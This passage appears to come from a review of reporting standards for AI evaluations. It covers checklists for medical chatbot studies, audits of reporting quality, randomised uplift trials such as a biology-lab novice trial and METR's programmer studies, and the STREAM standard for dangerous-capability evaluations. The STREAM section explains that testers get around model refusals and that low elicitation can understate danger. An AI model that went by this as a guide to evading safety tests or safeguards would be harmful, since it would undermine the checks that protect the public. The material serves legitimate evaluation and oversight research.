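MASAI's researchers could eventually find out which women had cancer, so they could tell when the software was wrong. Researchers testing a chatbot that gives therapy for depression rarely have a right answer to compare its replies with. If a patient writes that she has stopped seeing her friends, a therapist could sensibly ask why, suggest phoning one of them or just listen. Reviewers who applied CONSORT-AI to published trials, working with some of its developers, found it hard to define an error in such trials, or to measure errors other than obvious nonsense.

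Liu and colleagues leave the definition of an error to the investigators, preferably based on earlier evidence. This is reasonable for a guideline that covers tools as different as scan readers and insulin pumps, but a company can define errors so narrowly that it finds none. A chatbot company might count only the times its server failed to reply. A company can also comply without analysing errors if it explains why, for example by writing that errors in conversation are too subjective to count.

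Before a trial begins, the team could list the failures that matter. For a therapy chatbot, these might include failing to direct a suicidal patient to urgent help, giving false information about medication, and encouraging a patient to avoid treatment. Clinicians could then rate a random sample of conversations, with two rating each one separately, and the report could state how often they agreed.

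Sample size matters because the worst failures are probably rare. If one conversation in 500 contains a dangerous reply and the clinicians read 200 at random, they have a 67% chance of seeing no dangerous reply (0.998^200). They would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A report that "reviewers found no dangerous replies" therefore means little without the number of conversations they read. Teams can search for warning words such as "suicide" to find more risky conversations, but this misses patients who use other words.

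The alternative is to compare harms between the groups, such as how many patients in each got worse or needed emergency care. This doesn't require anyone to decide which replies were wrong, and it counts the mistakes of human therapists in the control group, which CONSORT-AI's item on errors leaves out. But most trials of digital therapies are probably too small to detect a rare harm, and small benefits to many patients could hide serious harm to a few. Researchers therefore need to read conversations as well as count outcomes, and CONSORT-AI does not yet include guidance on reporting what they find.

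## Reporting tests of existing language models in health care and other fields

Few chatbots are tested in randomised trials. In the most common kind of study, researchers put a list of questions to one or more commercial chatbots, grade the answers and publish the scores. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, a typical example, put 20 questions to five language models and graded the 100 answers. Such a study needs no patients, and researchers can collect the answers within days.

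If a team reports only that "ChatGPT answered 70% of questions about coughs correctly", a doctor can't tell whether the chatbot on her own phone would do better or worse.

### What decides a chatbot's score

OpenAI has run ChatGPT on many models, so readers need to know the exact model version and the date of the test.

Readers also need to know the prompt, whether the model had web access, and whether its reasoning mode was on. A team that types "Is my cough serious?" gives the model much less to work with than a team that adds the patient's age, temperature and symptoms. With web access, the model may find the clinical guideline the researchers used to write their answer key, and the score then measures how well it looks things up. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better on hard questions with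 it on.

Chance affects the score too. A language model picks each next piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Suppose a chatbot always gets 12 of 20 questions right, always gets four wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other four right. Its average score is 70%. If two teams each run the test once, there is a 29% chance that their scores will differ by at least ten percentage points. If each team asks every question five times and averages the results, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The bowel disease study collected one answer per question from each model, so its readers can't see this variation.

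The pneumonia model always gives the same answer for the same X-ray and needs no prompt. Guidelines for models of that kind, such as TRIPOD+AI, therefore offer little help with reporting repeated runs or prompts. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* criticizes both TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM, the checklist for medical imaging, for this.

Some studies have followed reporting guidelines that fit them poorly. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* compared chatbots' advice on back-related leg pain with clinical guidelines. It followed STROBE, a checklist for observational studies, and DECIDE-AI, which covers a system's first use on patients. Much of DECIDE-AI could not apply because the study had no patients and no doctors used the chatbots.

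### Four guidelines for medical studies

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI from prediction models to almost any use of a language model in medicine, including answering questions, summarising records, drafting notes and translating. Researchers first identify their study design (building a model, developing a method, testing an existing model, or testing one in a clinic) and then their task. The checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems; 32 of the subitems apply to every study and 18 only to certain designs or tasks. For example, a team that tests translations can skip the item on preparing texts for summarising. Gallifant and colleagues plan to update the guideline regularly.

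A team that tests an existing chatbot reports the model's name, version and last training date, how it generated the answers, and who graded them. If outsiders can't run their own copy of the model, the team also gives the date of the test. Two less obvious items help readers to spot inflated scores:

- Authors report which data they used to develop their prompts. If they tried ten prompts on the 20 test questions and kept the best, the score is probably too high.
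- Authors give the dates of the oldest and newest texts in the test set. Readers can compare these with the model's last training date, since a model trained up to 2025 may already have seen an exam that appeared online in 2022.

No item in the checklist mentions web access or reasoning mode, though authors could sensibly report both with the model's other settings. Only studies in clinics must state whether the researchers wrote a protocol or registered the study. A team that tests a chatbot on a list of questions can therefore comply without disclosing whether it chose its outcome in advance.

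Under CHART, the guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, authors report how they developed their prompts and put the questions to the chatbot, whether they archived the answers, and which answers could have harmed someone. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a CHART study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, also reports where the researchers were when they asked the questions. They tested the chatbots through the companies' own websites, as a member of the public would, so their results describe those products and may not hold for the same models under other settings.

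MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short checklist for studies of how accurately a language model performs a health-care task. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, it has six items: which model the researchers used, how they handled randomness, how they worded the prompts, how they structured them, how they optimised them, and whether the test data were independent of the training data.

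*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, by Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), is much broader. It has 44 items in six sections, on the model, the prompts, randomness, the data, the evaluation of outputs, and use in practice. It also covers models that read images. Researchers using the checklist report whether the chatbot remembered earlier questions, whether it could use tools, and how they would detect misuse or failures in a clinic.

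The experts who voted on REFINE rejected no items in either round, and the list grew from 39 items to 44. The lack of rejections is weak evidence that every item is essential, though the first draft may have been very good. About two-thirds of the group specialised in AI for radiology, and nobody outside the group tried out the checklist before its release. Mese and colleagues disclose both facts and plan to revise REFINE every two years.

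| Guideline | Studies it covers | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Building, adapting or testing a language model for almost any medical task | The default for most medical studies |
| CHART | Chatbots that summarise evidence or give health advice | The questions are ones that patients or doctors would ask a chatbot |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Accuracy of a language model in health care | As a quick check that the essentials are there |
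| REFINE | Language models and other general-purpose models in medicine, including those that read images | The model reads scans, or the study concerns its use in a clinic |

Mese and colleagues suggest using CONSORT-AI to report a randomised trial of a language model and REFINE to report the model itself. For most other studies, one of the longer guidelines should be enough, because they overlap heavily. More specialised lists keep appearing, such as *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* for studies of medical summaries, but authors who complete several of them will mostly repeat the same details, such as the model's version number and the prompt.

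### Audits of medical studies

Ko and colleagues (2025) used MI-CLEAR-LLM to check 159 medical studies of language models from November 2022 to June 2024, all from journals in the top tenth of their field. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, summarise the results:

| Detail | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% |
| Cutoff date of the training data | 54.1% |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% |
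| Exact prompt | 49.1% |
| How the researchers handled randomness | 15.1% |
| Whether the model had web access | 6.3% |

Almost all of the 159 papers named the model, but about half left out the prompt, so nobody could repeat those tests exactly. Reporting in less selective journals is probably worse. All the papers came out before TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, so these figures can serve as a baseline for judging whether the two guidelines improve reporting.

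Chen and colleagues (2026) found 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 evaluations of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, or 0.4%. About two-thirds of the models in these studies came from OpenAI. The team used GPT-5 to sort 12,894 records. Checked against human reviewers, it found 91% of the relevant papers and correctly rejected 92% of the others, so the team may have missed a few trials. Even with several more, trials would make up well under 1% of the literature. Most of the other studies can show how well a model answers questions, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

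### Frontier Lag

Gringras and Salahshoor studied how far the language models tested in published papers lagged behind the best model available at the time of the test. They collected 18,574 papers that tested named models, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, plus a large group that fits none of these fields.

To measure this, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. If a paper tested several models, they counted only the best one. In the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate a gap, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap grew by about four points per year of publication. In 17% of the papers, the researchers had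 tested the best model of the day.

The team also examined what was left out of the papers whose full text they could read, about a quarter of the total. Of 4,757 full texts, 18.4% gave the date of the test (28% in medicine and 5% in coding). Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

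An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models the researchers tested. This is becoming more common. Someone who reads only the abstract might mistake a finding about a cheap 2023 chatbot for a fact about AI in 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether papers that conclude AI can't do a task tend to use older models. They found no clear difference in the gap when they compared papers with negative and positive conclusions.

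The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Most papers don't date their tests, so the team assumed that they took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 14.8 points if they had assumed the day of publication, and 3.8 if they had assumed a full year's delay. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.5 points, less than half the difference between the two Claude models.

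One explanation is that researchers usually run their tests more than 180 days before publication, so the team compared the tested models with ones that did not exist yet. But the 746 papers may also be unusual, because researchers who record their dates may take more care in choosing a model. The papers with available full texts also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap for 2024 papers was only 2.2 points. The typical paper therefore tests a weaker model than the best one available, but the gap may be much smaller than the headline figure. Some gap is expected, because no paper can test a model better than the best one available.

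A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extracted the data from the papers. The two authors coded a sample themselves to check the extraction, but they agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. They disclose that they did not stop and fix the procedure, although their registered plan required this when agreement was so low. Another language model, directed by one author, settled their disagreements. These problems probably don't change the main findings much. The median gap ranged from 10.45 to 14.01 points across different ways of choosing each paper's main model, and the share of sweeping abstracts was 50.2% using one author's labels and 58.6% using the other's.

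The audit measures how old and weak the tested models were, which doesn't show that any paper was wrong. A test of an older model can be accurate, and it can be useful if patients still use that model. New models come out so fast that most published tests will describe an older one, so authors need to make clear which model their conclusions apply to.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for tests of existing language models in any field. They describe it as a specialised version of REFORMS.

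| Topic | What authors report |
|---|---|
| The model | 1. Exact version, as the provider names it<br>2. Provider and means of access<br>3. Dates of the test |
| The comparison | 4. The model's place in its family, such as "mini", and why the researchers chose it<br>5. Whether the claim concerns the best available AI, AI in everyday use or one class of model<br>6. What they compared it with, such as doctors or another model |
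| The settings | 7. Reasoning mode on or off<br>8. Amount of reasoning<br>9. Tools and web access<br>10. Any additional software around the model, and whether the exchange had several turns<br>11. Prompting strategy |
| The results | 12. Randomness settings and number of runs per question<br>13. Whether the conclusions match the evidence |

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it fails item 1, 5 or 7, and estimate that meeting all three takes about two sentences. A separate document explaining the checklist lists items 1 and 3 instead, and the two versions have not been reconciled. Any minimum should include the date, because without it readers can't tell which better models were available.

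TRIPOD-LLM has items on the model version, date, prompts and settings, contrary to Gringras and Salahshoor's claim that it and other existing guidelines don't cover them. For medical studies, VERSIO-AI mainly adds explicit items on reasoning mode, tools and the scope of the claim. It would make a bigger difference in law or education, where no established checklist covers these tests. Software engineering already has an eight-item list by Baltes and colleagues (2025), but it is for researchers who use language models as a tool in their studies.

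VERSIO-AI also has weaknesses. Two people wrote it without a Delphi survey, and they are still inviting comments. None of its items covers the test questions, so researchers could complete it without revealing that the questions came from a website in the model's training data.

To see how it works, suppose an abstract ends with this sentence:

> AI chatbots are not yet safe for triaging patients with a cough.

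If the study behind it was a small test of one cheap model, an abstract that follows VERSIO-AI might read:

> In August 2026, we tested gpt-5.4-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model of the kind a clinic might install, on 100 written cases of cough. Its urgency ratings matched those of a panel of GPs in 68 cases, averaged over five runs with reasoning off and no web access. Other GPs agreed with the panel on 81. We did not test more capable models.

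This version names the model, makes clear that the claim concerns low-cost models in clinics, and discloses that reasoning was off, so it meets items 1, 5 and 7. The methods section would supply the rest:

> We sent each case to the model through OpenAI's API on five occasions between 3 and 7 August 2026, as a single message with no worked examples, no tools and default randomness settings. The appendix contains the full prompt.

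Some authors already limit their claims to the period they tested. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of advice on bacterial vaginosis, restricts its findings to answers from a five-day period and does not claim a stable ranking of the chatbots.

The new abstract also drops the word "safe", because the researchers measured agreement with GPs, whereas safety depends on how serious the model's 32 mistakes were. VERSIO-AI has no item on the kinds of error a model makes, but TRIPOD-LLM and CHART do, so a medical team would still need to complete one of them.

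## Reporting experiments on people who use AI

A chatbot that agrees with a panel of GPs on 68 of 100 written cases may still not help a nurse who consults it at work. She may leave out a symptom, overlook good advice or believe bad advice. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give the chatbot to some nurses, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do. AI researchers call this an *uplift study*, an experiment that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do.

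Uplift studies are the AI evaluations closest to clinical trials, because most of them randomly assign participants. The MASAI trial randomly assigned the women who came for screening, whereas an uplift study usually assigns the people who use the AI and measures their own performance. Some uplift studies measure how fast programmers work, and others test whether AI would help an untrained person with laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. The name is slightly misleading, since access to AI can also slow people down or make their work worse.

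### What readers need to know

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' model reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned a whole project. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews are weaker evidence about studies that companies run themselves.

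Researchers can randomly assign people, whole teams or individual tasks to the AI or no-AI condition, and the report has to state which they assigned. If they assign tasks, each person works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between people matter less and the study needs fewer participants. But a programmer may learn a technique from the AI on one task and use it on a later task without AI. Readers also need to know how much experience the participants had with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift among complete beginners, and possibly more if the same people had six months to practise. Researchers who want to know whether AI would help a terrorist have to recruit stand-ins, such as students, whose motives are different.

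Reports also need to define "without AI". Programmers had code-completion software long before they had chatbots, and many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links. A novice with a chatbot may do far better than a novice with no tools, but only a little better than one with internet access.

The model may also change during the study. One interviewee's team noticed that a model had started refusing requests more often, although its name had not changed. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two models. If it reaches some participants before others, the comparison may be biased.

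*Control-group contamination* happens when people assigned to work without the AI tool use it anyway. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the experimental drug independently, but a student in an uplift study probably has a chatbot on her phone. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, participants may use AI after hours or get help indirectly from other participants. The interviewees suggested lending out restricted laptops, blocking websites and offering an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to cheating.

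Even moderate cheating means a trial needs many more people. Suppose 5% of people can do a task with the internet and 10% can do it with AI. If one in five people in the control group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit, the control group's success rate rises to 6%, and the gap shrinks from five percentage points to four. The trial would then need about 720 people in each group to detect the gap reliably, instead of 435.

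Finally, a study has to measure the ability it makes a claim about. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In one, 57 novices worked on biology tasks at a computer, and AI made them about four times as accurate. This is evidence that AI helped them answer questions, but it doesn't show that they could do the work by hand. A study that finds no uplift on one route to a weapon also can't rule out uplift on routes it didn't test.

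### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which appeared in May 2026, turns concerns like these into 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from an established framework for judging experiments, and the fifth adapts the TOP guidelines on openness:

- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the ability it is said to measure. A study that scores "writing quality" by counting words has little.
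- *Internal validity* concerns whether access to AI caused the difference, or whether contamination, dropouts or a model update did.
- *External validity* concerns which other people, tasks and models the result applies to.
- *Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data support the size and certainty of the claimed effect.
- *Transparency, repeatability and verification* concern whether outsiders can check the work.

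Unlike CONSORT, the list covers how to run a study as well as how to report it. For example, researchers should choose a single primary outcome in advance, measure participants' AI skills before assigning them to groups, and give the control group the same software with the AI switched off. They should record who used AI and, in the main analysis, keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups. They should also look for harms, such as participants losing a skill by relying on the AI, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing.

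The team sorts openness into four levels. At the first, researchers disclose whether they followed each practice, such as preregistration. At the second, they share the data, code and materials. At the third, an independent person confirms that the shared material is complete and that the code produces the reported numbers. At the fourth, independent researchers repeat the work by rerunning the analysis, trying other reasonable analyses or collecting new data. Researchers may make stronger claims when their study meets more of these levels.

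The team also provides a sentence template for claims. Authors fill in the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the length of the study, then state that anything beyond this needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes further than the study does, and readers can easily apply this test to any abstract.

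The guidelines have much weaker support than CONSORT. The paper reports no Delphi survey, and nobody has tested whether studies that follow the list are better. The researchers used Claude to help suggest candidate guidelines, which people then selected and revised. They decided against a shorter version for smaller teams because they consider the guidelines too interdependent to adopt in part. Small teams may therefore ignore the list.

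### How many people a trial needs

The team's most demanding guideline lowers the p-value threshold for new claims about the effects of AI from the usual 0.05 to 0.005, because early false positives could mislead researchers in a young field.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the threshold and on its *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect, which is conventionally 80%. If a proportion p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it, and p̄ is the average of the two, each group needs about

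n = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Here b is 0.84 for 80% power, and a is 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05 or 2.81 for 0.005. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the first threshold gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435. The second gives (1.046 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 740.

| Success rate without and with AI | People per group, p < 0.05 | People per group, p < 0.005 |
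|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 740 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 240 |
| 5% and 20% | 75 | 130 |

The stricter threshold therefore increases the size of the first trial by 70%, from 870 people to 1,480. The guidelines state that it requires larger samples, and they relax it for direct replications and very large preregistered studies. Testing whether AI helps beginners more than experts roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

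A stricter threshold also means that a team that can't afford more people will miss more real effects. With 77 people per group, a trial has an 81% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20% at the usual threshold, but only a 50% chance at the stricter one. Missing more real effects in exchange for fewer false positives may be worthwhile when a company claims that its product makes workers faster. It is a bad trade when a company claims that its model would not help a terrorist, because missing a real effect is then the more dangerous mistake. For that kind of claim, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than the p-value.

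After trying out its protocol on volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The paper argued that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But companies and governments do use uplift studies to decide whether to release a model, and they can't judge how large an effect might be from a detailed description of a few volunteers. A good report can include both detailed descriptions and statistical tests.

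### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions.

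An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training on language models. The researchers couldn't hide the group assignments from participants, but the staff who assessed the samples didn't know them.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In the sentence template, the result looks like this:

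In an eight-week experiment with 153 novices in one laboratory, those with access to mid-2025 AI models were an estimated 0.79 times as likely to complete three core virology tasks as those with internet access alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Conclusions about other people, newer models or complete projects would need further evidence.

The trial's 153 participants were enough to rule out a very large benefit from AI. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, well below the 27% that biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted. This is some reassurance that these models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists.

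The trial can't show that AI made no difference. The upper end of the interval is a 2.62-fold increase over the control group's success rate, which would mean that about 17% of the people using AI succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given a trial of 150 people 90% power, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the team calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

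A trial large enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% at the stricter threshold would have needed 1,480 people and up to about 230,000 hours in the laboratory. In the actual trial, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 24,000 hours across the group.

Hong and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in the partial results. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter. Pooling is sensible when few people finish the hard tasks, and the team labels the analysis as post hoc. However, the estimate applies to a typical single task, and a headline that "AI makes novices 1.4 times as successful" would leave out its uncertainty and the fact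 that it came from a post hoc pooled model.

The AI group also had a higher success rate in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the gap was wider (p = 0.025), but this analysis excludes people after randomisation, and those who left may have been the ones who were struggling. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps within the tasks, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

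The report is unusually thorough in documenting changes to the trial's methods. The team registered the trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. The report discloses that they replaced the planned significance test because so few people succeeded, and that they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original. They made both changes before unblinding, a safeguard the PATHWAY-2 team also relied on.

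One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies whose models the trial used. The Forum also had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The report discloses this and states that funders had no authority over the design.

### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

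Listing the tasks first matters because AI can change how people divide their work. A programmer who splits one job into three small ones looks three times as productive if researchers count finished jobs. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance and measured the time each one took.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.03, which would make the finding suggestive but short of the guidelines' threshold for a new claim. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether AI helped them.

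The next table compares the two reports on the points that a reader needs to settle.

| Question | Hong and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was randomised? | Clear: 153 people | Clear: 246 tasks by 16 people, 25 of them randomised by a different method |
| What could the control group use? | Clear: the internet, with AI tools blocked | Clear: no generative AI, but search engines that sometimes use AI |
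| Which model version? | Partly: named model families, with two new models added during the trial | Partly: mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but any tool allowed |
| How did the team check compliance? | Well: blocked websites, usage logs and an exit survey, in which 4 of 76 controls admitted some AI use | Fairly well: screen recordings, of which the team labelled 143 hours, or 29% of the working time |
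| Does the outcome match the claim? | Partly: real laboratory work, but separate tasks and no need to obtain materials or set up a laboratory | Mostly: real work that other programmers usually reviewed, but self-reported time |

Neither trial tested one fixed model. Participants in the laboratory got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the companies released them, the second only days before the trial ended. This is closer to how people use AI, but the result reflects the models used over a summer and can't be attributed to any one of them. Excluding the four participants who admitted cheating did not change the conclusions, although others may have cheated without admitting it.

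Both teams limit their claims. Becker and colleagues write that their result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't speed up the same people. Hong and colleagues warn against using their own result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why the programmers' trial was hard to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR had concluded that the data were unreliable. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%, but both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown.

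The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit of AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the other six. AI would cut her total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If she leaves those four tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving.

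Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Other programmers ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so nobody could tell exactly how long each task took.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found an overall speedup of about 6% in the data, which rose to about 20% when it deliberately favoured AI in its assumptions about the missing people and tasks.

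A report on a trial like this therefore has to cover the people who declined to take part, the people who dropped out later, and the tasks that participants never submitted. METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing which tasks to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Randomising programmers instead of tasks would make participants less likely to hold tasks back, but people who refuse to work without AI would be even less likely to sign up, and METR would need more participants to measure the effect as precisely.

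## Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models

Companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They publish the results in a *model report*, which some call a system card or model card. Much of the safety evidence they publish comes from benchmarks, because a large uplift study can take months and companies often have much less time before they release a model.

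The company then compares the results with a threshold from its own safety policy. According to an issue brief from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, the biological thresholds published so far differ only slightly. Most are defined by whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

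Suppose a model report gives only a score of 24% on a biology test and the conclusion "below threshold". The model may know little biology, or the score may be low because the questions were badly written, the model refused to answer many of them, or the testers put little effort into *elicitation*, which is everything done to draw performance out of a model, such as prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The reader also doesn't know what score would have crossed the threshold. These omissions matter more than they would for an ordinary benchmark, where a company wants a high score and so has a strong incentive to find the best prompt. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score lets the company release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions.

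Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological tests in recent model reports. The most common were publicly described benchmarks, on which models had quickly reached very high scores. Outsiders could learn very little about the quality of most of the other tests.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, was published in August 2025 by a team from research organisations including GovAI, METR and SecureBio. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites CONSORT as a precedent, along with preregistration in social science and reproducibility checklists in machine learning, but its criteria grew out of a 2024 checklist by team member Luca Righetti for reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each reworked that checklist separately and merged their drafts. Twenty-three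 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies then commented, whereas CONSORT-AI's participants voted on every item.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
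| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and the scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; how people (three criteria) or an AI model (three criteria) graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested; which safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them; prompts, tools, number of attempts and time limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Suitable summary scores, such as the average and the highest; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
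| Baseline performance | 5 | Who else took the test, how they scored and under what conditions (three criteria), or why nobody did and what the developer used for comparison (two criteria) |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have changed it, and whether the developer registered this in advance; expected improvements; how long the team had to consider the results; disagreements |

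Some criteria would be unusual in a medical guideline. For example, developers are encouraged to report a model's highest score as well as its average, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, its average is 20%, but someone who tries ten times and can recognise a correct answer has an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8^10).

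The team also wants developers to test models with and without safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly until somebody gets around the refusals. But removing safeguards can also make a model perform worse. In two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher. A developer that tests only one version could therefore underestimate the danger.

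STREAM also distinguishes scores that "rule out" a capability from scores that "rule in" one. In one of its examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

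A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a specified minimum, and otherwise nothing. For elicitation, the minimum includes how the testers prompted the model and which tools it had. Full marks also require resource limits, sampling settings and, if possible, example prompts. An assessor scores each test separately but can score the interpretation criteria once for the whole report. The team considers a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion.

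Only information in the model report counts. If a benchmark's creators published human scores elsewhere, the developer has to repeat them in the report. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

STREAM's scoring has some weaknesses. Each criterion carries the same weight, so stating the number of questions earns as much as stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Some requirements hold only "where applicable", and an outsider often can't tell whether they apply. Like CONSORT, STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks even if its test was useless and its release decision reckless.

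It also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. The team thinks extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward, but warns that the criteria are not sufficient for uplift studies or *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team planned to update the standard, but no second version seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Three model reports from 2025

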